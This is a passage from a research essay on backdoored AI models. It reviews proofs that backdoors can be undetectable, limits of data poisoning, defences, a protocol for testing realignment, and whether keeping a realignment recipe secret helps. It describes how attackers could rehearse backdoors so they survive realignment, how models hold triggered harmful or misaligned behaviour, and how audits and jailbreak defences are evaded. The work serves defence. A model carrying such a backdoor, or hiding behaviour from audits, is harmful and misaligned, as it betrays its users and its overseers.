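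- An attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester who only sees its answers can find an input on which it differs from the original. The trigger is a valid digital signature hidden in the input, which only the attacker can produce. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.
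- For one simple kind of network, with a single hidden layer of random features, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect even with the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve.
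- An attacker can rewrite any network, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent never changes it, whatever the loss.

A defender would notice the immunity to training in the last result, because it covers the whole network. Immunity limited to the backdoor would be harder to notice. Goldwasser and colleagues report that most natural versions of their signature backdoor survive gradient descent, but they did not try to hide that backdoor from someone who inspects the weights. They left open whether the backdoor in the random-feature network can be made to survive further training. They therefore did not show that a single backdoor can both escape inspection of the weights and survive a realignment pass, and none of their constructions is a language model.

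An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. In experiments on models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, attackers' models learned a simple secret rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and defenders' models learned it with 85% to 93%. When the rule was cryptographically hard, neither side's models did better than chance.

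This means that if data poisoning can plant a backdoor, someone can reconstruct it. However, the coding assistant's defender has no labelled examples of triggered prompts, and Kaneko's theorem does not cover detecting or removing a backdoor.

### Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A defender might not need to find the trigger in advance if they can recognise it when somebody uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied this at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) as a game with four steps:

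1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function that answers yes or no.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to say which.

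With unlimited computing time, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d × ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor. The number d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class of functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender can therefore win almost every time only if ε is much smaller than 1/d. The winning strategy is to train several new models on small samples of the suspect function's answers and let them vote on the given input. The samples are small enough that most will miss the altered inputs, so the vote approximates the original function.

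ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* explains that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For the guarantee to apply to a model with 8 billion parameters, the backdoor would have to alter far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A stated year is much too common a trigger to meet this condition.

The guarantee disappears under a realistic limit on computing time. Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that do the same thing. It is a worst-case result about deliberately scrambled functions. They found a fast defence for simpler classes, such as small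 decision trees with uniformly random inputs.

The random trigger is the least realistic part of the game, since real attackers choose their own. ARC acknowledges that if the attacker chose the trigger, the defender could in general do no better than chance. This weakens the positive result as a guide to practice, but not the negative result, because the attack already succeeds with a trigger the attacker didn't choose.

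### Removal without detection

In some cases, a backdoor can be removed without checking whether the model has one. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) present methods for doing this in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, and compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

Suppose the right answers are known to lie on a straight line, y = 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model answer 100 when x is 5. The defender can find the correct answer without asking about x = 5. They ask about x = 1 and x = 2, get 3 and 5, and extend the line to x = 5, which gives 11. The real method works in many dimensions, picks its points at random, repeats the calculation several times and takes the median. The attacker can't corrupt many of those points, because the model must be accurate on most inputs to pass an ordinary accuracy test.

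Goldwasser and colleagues prove that versions of this approach work when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a function with a few large Fourier coefficients. The Fourier method produces an entire clean model, while the other two clean one answer at a time. All three need a known distribution of inputs, which must be uniform in the linear and Fourier cases. To guarantee an error below δ with n input dimensions, the basic linear method also needs a model that is usually accurate to within δ/(20n).

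The proofs hold however the attacker built the model, but only if the right answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, and nobody knows of one for requests such as "write a login page". Realignment is also meant to remove a backdoor without detecting it, but it has no comparable guarantee for language models.

### A test protocol

Without a proof, the defender can at least test the realignment recipe on backdoors whose triggers they know. One way to do this for the coding assistant is:

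1. Before the pass, compare the weights with the developer's published ones, run a trigger scanner, and keep an untouched copy of the model.
2. List the behaviour classes of concern and decide what will count as a failure. For insecure code, this could be any new vulnerability that a security scanner and a human reviewer both confirm.
3. Plant a different backdoor in each of several spare copies. Vary the trigger (a word, a date, a topic) and the flaw, and include some flaws that the realignment data doesn't cover. Use full fine-tuning for at least half, because those backdoors tend to last longer.
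4. Give the suspect model, the spare copies and an unaltered control the same realignment pass. The best control is a trusted model of the same design. Failing that, an untouched copy of the suspect will do. Save several checkpoints, since a backdoor can weaken and then return as training continues.
5. Test the suspect model on at least 3,000 different prompts for each class, drawn from real use where possible. Zero failures would put the rate below about 0.1% for prompts of that kind. Include code templates, agentic tasks and unusual system prompts.
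6. Test the spare copies with and without their triggers, and compare the full answers. Check that ordinary coding ability has survived.
7. Train every model further on the data the company plans to use, and separately on small amounts of insecure code. Repeat step 6 at several points, giving the control the same triggers.

If a planted backdoor survives step 6, or returns in step 7 faster than the same behaviour appears in the control, the recipe has failed on a backdoor that nobody designed to resist it. The defender should then assume any hidden behaviour in the suspect model may also have survived.

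A clean result is harder to interpret. The formula for prompts also applies to backdoors, but the test includes far fewer backdoors than prompts. If the defender plants 15 backdoors and the realignment pass removes all of them, the 95% upper bound on the share that would survive is still 18%. This bound applies to the hidden backdoor only if it resembles the planted ones.

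## Private realignment recipes and attackers who adapt

The test protocol for the coding assistant uses backdoors that nobody designed to survive the realignment pass, but an adaptive attacker would design one to survive it. The defender's simplest response is to keep the recipe (the data, training method and settings of the pass) private. This helps, but less over time, and an attacker can prepare for a realignment pass without seeing the recipe.

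### The order of moves

Suppose the defender is a company that downloads models and realigns each one before using it. The contest with its attackers goes in rounds:

1. An attacker plants a backdoor in a model and publishes it.
2. The company downloads the model, realigns it and puts it to work.
3. The attacker tries the trigger on the company's product and finds out whether the backdoor survived.
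4. The next attacker, who may be the same person, plants a new backdoor with this result in mind.

Within a round, the company trains last. The attacker can't change the weights after the company downloads them, so the backdoor has to survive whatever the company does next. The company can even write its training data after the download, so the attacker can't have seen it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that later stages of a language model's training can overwrite poison from earlier ones.

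Realigning a model after an attack would help the company much more if it knew what the attacker had done. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a backdoor that made the model give harmful answers to 98.6% of triggered requests. After standard realignment, the rate was still 98.1%. When the defender knew one feature of the attack, but not the trigger, and trained against that feature with the same settings, the rate fell to 4.3%.

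The informed pass lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, from about 47% to 43%, and its score on a strict test of instruction-following from 75% to 61%. The standard pass lowered the MMLU-Pro score by about as much but achieved almost nothing. A defender without the information could also reach 4.3% by going through the data seven times instead of three, but the MMLU-Pro score would then fall to 38%.

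So defenders learn between rounds too. Once somebody has taken one backdoor apart, later defenders can train against its design.

### How long a recipe stays secret

Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that attackers get hold of the recipe. The chance that it is still secret after t months is 0.95^t, which falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 / ln 0.95 ≈ 13.5

If the chance of a leak is 5% per month, the chance of exposure is 46% after one year and 71% after two. The 5% is invented, but a company could reach it without being very careless. Five independent routes, each with a 1% chance of a leak per month, give a combined monthly chance of 4.9%.

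Suppliers are one such route. In March 2026, hackers used a tampered open-source library to get into Mercor, a company that produces training data for several leading AI developers. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have exposed how Mercor's clients select and label data and plan their training. Meta paused its work with Mercor.

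Staff also take what they know to their next job. xAI alleged in court that a former engineer had disclosed its post-training techniques for Grok 4 in a recruiting presentation at OpenAI. The allegation remains unproven, and a judge dismissed the case against OpenAI in June 2026. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that, under the ruling, a company that passively receives a secret has not misappropriated it. A developer may therefore have no claim against a firm that learns its recipe in a job interview.

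The realigned model can also leak the recipe. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) prompted open models with only the markers that begin a user's turn, and the models often produced text very close to their own post-training examples. The researchers estimate that comparing the wording alone would have missed at least nine-tenths of these matches. A new model trained on the extracted text regained a meaningful part of the original's performance, so such text would probably also be good enough for testing a backdoor.

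The method needs control over how the prompt is formatted, which users of closed models don't normally have. But training text can leak from closed models in other ways. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document about its intended character, with almost no variation when he regenerated the answer ten times. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, quotes Anthropic's Amanda Askell confirming that the document was real and that the company had trained the model on it. Anthropic released the full document in January 2026 (Willison, 2026, *Claude's new constitution*). The document was a statement of values unrelated to backdoors, but a realignment dataset could presumably leak in the same way.

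Companies also deliberately disclose much about their realignment recipes. Microsoft, for example, announced the size and general subject of the datasets used to make *MAI-DS-R1*. Even an undisclosed recipe probably consists of published methods and public datasets with some changes.

A leak helps only attackers who haven't yet planted their backdoor, so the company gains by replacing its recipe often. If a recipe has a 5% chance of leaking each month, it has a 14% chance of leaking within three months and a 46% chance within a year. But replacing it helps only if the new recipe differs from the old one in a way that affects whether the backdoor survives.

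### Rehearsing without the recipe

An attacker who never learns the recipe can still guess at it. They can try a range of plausible realignment passes on copies of the backdoored model and keep the version of the backdoor that survives most of them. Because they know the trigger, they can test directly whether each pass removed the backdoor, which the defender cannot do. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report that their backdoor got past all seven defences they tested at standard settings, and that the attacker did not need to know the defender's data or configuration.

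An attacker doesn't have to guess the defender's training examples very accurately. Realignment is useful only because training on some examples changes the model's behaviour on others that the defender never wrote. For the same reason, an attacker's substitute examples will often have much the same effect as the defender's real ones.

An attacker can also use the bound from the defender's test protocol. If a finished backdoor survives 15 new realignment recipes in a row, probably no more than 18% of similar recipes would remove it.

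An attacker may also be able to avoid the recipe altogether. Li and colleagues tested defences that act before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that those built for one phase rarely worked against attacks in another.

Rehearsing against a defence doesn't always help the attacker, though. *Selective Channel Restoration for Backdoored Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested a defence that moves selected parts of a network back towards the base model's weights. Even when the attacker simulated the whole procedure while planting the backdoor, the defence cut the attack success rate to nearly zero in most settings. This may be because the attacker can't alter the base model's weights. A company that compares a download with the developer's published weights has the same advantage. However, the researchers designed this test for their own defence, and outsiders might find a better attack.

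### Does a recipe have a key?

Cryptographers faced a similar question long before computers. In his 1883 article *La cryptographie militaire*, Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. One is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it can fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. Another is that its users must be able to change the key whenever they like.

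In *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern version of the principle, which is that security should rest only on the choice of key and everything else should count as public knowledge. More broadly, every secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe remark that people often forget that the key should be easy to replace.

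A key protects a message because there are too many keys to try, a new one takes almost no effort to make, and knowing the old one doesn't help an attacker work out the new one. We can judge the parts of a realignment recipe by the same three criteria. Most of the entries in this table are informed guesses, since they would be hard to confirm without many training runs.

| Part of the recipe | Can the defender change it easily? | Would a change upset the attacker's rehearsals? |
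|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Yes, at no cost | Probably not, if most seeds give similar results |
| Individual training examples | Fairly easily | Not much, if the new ones are of the same kind |
| Learning rate and length of the pass | Yes | Often, but only some values leave the model usable |
| Behaviour classes covered | Slowly | Yes, if the attacker relied on a gap |
| Training method | Slowly, because of side effects | Sometimes, but there are few to choose from |

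The seed and the individual examples look most like a key because the defender can replace them easily, but replacing them probably changes the outcome least. The training method is closer to a fixed algorithm, because a company may need months to check that a new method doesn't damage its models, and most of the candidate methods are published.

Learning rate is an exception. In the pirate experiments, a higher rate stopped backdoors in far fewer steps. An attacker who tested a backdoor only against low rates could be surprised by a defender who used a higher one, but testing higher rates wouldn't take long.

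There are also far fewer plausible recipes than cryptographic keys. Ten methods, ten data mixtures and five learning rates give 500 combinations, about the number of values a nine-bit key can take. A 128-bit key, a common length in modern ciphers, can take more than 10^38 values. The attacker wouldn't need to try all 500 recipes, because many would affect the backdoor in the same way.

The list of behaviour classes is probably the detail most worth hiding. If the realignment data contains nothing about importing unfamiliar software packages, an attacker who knows this can make the assistant import one. IAPS describes the same tactic used against data filters in a fictional scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence operatives break into an AI company, work out what its filters let through, and flood public code repositories with poisoned data that will pass them. Hiding a gap like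 this delays attackers, but it would be better for the company to write the missing examples.

The attacker's trigger is much more like a key, since there are too many possible triggers for a defender to try. An attacker can pick a new trigger for every model, and finding an old one doesn't reveal the new one. The attack's design is harder to replace, and the drop from 98.1% to 4.3% shows how much an attacker can lose when the defender learns part of that design. Neither side's system fully meets Kerckhoffs's standard.

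His principle doesn't require the company to publish its recipe. Petitcolas notes that designers only have to treat the method as public while they are creating it. The company can therefore develop a recipe that should work even if everyone knew it, and then keep it private.

### Testing against an attacker who knows the recipe

To find out whether a recipe would work in public, the company has to test it against people who know it. Machine-learning security researchers have had to relearn this several times. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads). The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. Attacks tailored to each defence and run with large amounts of computing power succeeded more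 than 90% of the time against most of them.

Against two defences that rely on prompt design, standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and tailored attacks more than 95% of the time. Three other defences train the model on examples of attacks in the hope that it will resist new ones, which is fairly similar to a realignment pass. None of the 12 defences proved robust. Nasr and colleagues say that earlier work on backdoor and poisoning defences shows a similar pattern.

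*Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) found a milder version of the effect in a different setting, where attackers try to work out which data a developer used. Against one defence, a fixed attack scored only 0.548, but an attack adapted to the defence scored 0.694, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The results on jailbreaks don't carry over directly to realignment. Someone writing a jailbreak can test prompts on the defended model and try another when one fails, whereas someone planting a backdoor has to settle on a design before realignment begins. This makes a single round harder for the backdoor attacker, who can make up some of the disadvantage by rehearsing the attack and learning from earlier rounds.

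The company could measure how much secrecy helps by hiring two red teams, groups of testers who play the attacker, and giving the recipe to only one of them. Each team plants a backdoor designed to survive realignment, and the company then runs its realignment pass with new random seeds and examples that neither team has seen. The difference between the teams' success rates is the effect of secrecy.

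Suppose the uninformed team's backdoors survive 5% of the time and the informed team's survive 80% of the time. With a 46% chance that the recipe leaks within a year, an attack at the end of that year would succeed with probability

0.54 × 5% + 0.46 × 80% ≈ 39.5%

A company that tested only with the uninformed team would believe the figure was 5%. If the two teams did equally well, the secrecy would add no protection.

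Secrecy makes it harder for anyone outside the company to run tests like this. Rando and colleagues accept that companies' growing reliance on obscurity has helped protect users from harmful content, but worry that it also prevents rigorous evaluation by independent researchers, so apparent gains in safety may reduce understanding of what works. An outside red team bound by a confidentiality agreement would partly solve this, though each extra person who sees the recipe might leak it.

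### The case for withholding details

Forethought's research note of January 2026 makes a reasonable case for some secrecy. It proposes exercises in which a red team tries to poison a model, for instance by giving it a secret loyalty, and a blue team tries to detect the poisoning. If the red team can run the blue team's audits itself, it can keep adjusting the model until the audits find nothing. Without that access, it has to submit a model without knowing whether it will pass. The note suggests that if experiments show that practising against the audits gives the red team a large advantage, AI companies should restrict who can see the details of their audits and data filters.

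The note also considers letting the blue team use more computing power and data, or move last, fine-tuning the model however it likes after the red team has finished. A defender who moves last could plant ten passwords that trigger bad behaviour, then a master password that overrides them all. The master password would go into the model's context during deployment, in the hope that it would override the attacker's password too. The defender could choose a different random master password for every model, much like a secret key. Forethought offers this as a question for research, and an attacker could practise against it with master passwords of their own.

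The note's author doesn't expect advantages like these to be enough in the end, and prefers what the note calls Plan A, in which a company audits its models, ensures that nobody can swap a deployed model for another, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. An attacker then can't add unrecorded data. The company can filter out poisoned data before training and use the saved data to guide its audits afterwards.

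Plan B is Plan A without the record. The author sees it as a temporary measure while companies build a record, but would still put about 55% of new research effort into Plan B and 40% into Plan A. If superhuman AI arrives within a few years, companies will probably have only Plan B in place.

The preference for tracking data makes sense given the attackers the note considers, who include foreign hackers, employees and misaligned AI systems. An employee or AI system involved in realignment may already know the recipe, but a tamper-proof record would still work against them. Secrecy would have some use under Plan A, because an attacker who can practise against the data filters may find poison that gets through.

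A company that downloads a finished model can't follow Plan A, since it has no record of how the developer, or anyone who modified the model later, trained it. Two of its few advantages are that it moves last and can keep its data private. It should use both, but it shouldn't rely on keeping the data private for long.

### When secrecy doesn't matter

If a hidden behaviour arose by accident, there is no attacker to keep the realignment recipe from. When GPT-4o learned from poisonous recipes, nobody chose fish as a trigger or designed the misaligned answers to survive HHH training. Publishing the realignment recipe would not make such a fault harder to remove, and would probably help, because other developers could point out contexts that the data had missed, such as code templates or lesson plans. The same applies to faults caused by a contractor's careless coding examples.

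Once the company has downloaded a model, keeping the realignment recipe secret also gives no further protection against a backdoor in it. The attacker can't change the downloaded copy, so releasing the recipe now would help attackers only with later models.

Often the defender can't tell whether a fault was planted, as with the insecure code that CrowdStrike got from DeepSeek-R1. In such cases the defender could publish its method and test results but withhold the individual examples and any dummy triggers, such as those that Iwahana and colleagues use. Withholding them has little downside, and if the recipe has already held up against a red team that knew it, a leak should do little harm.
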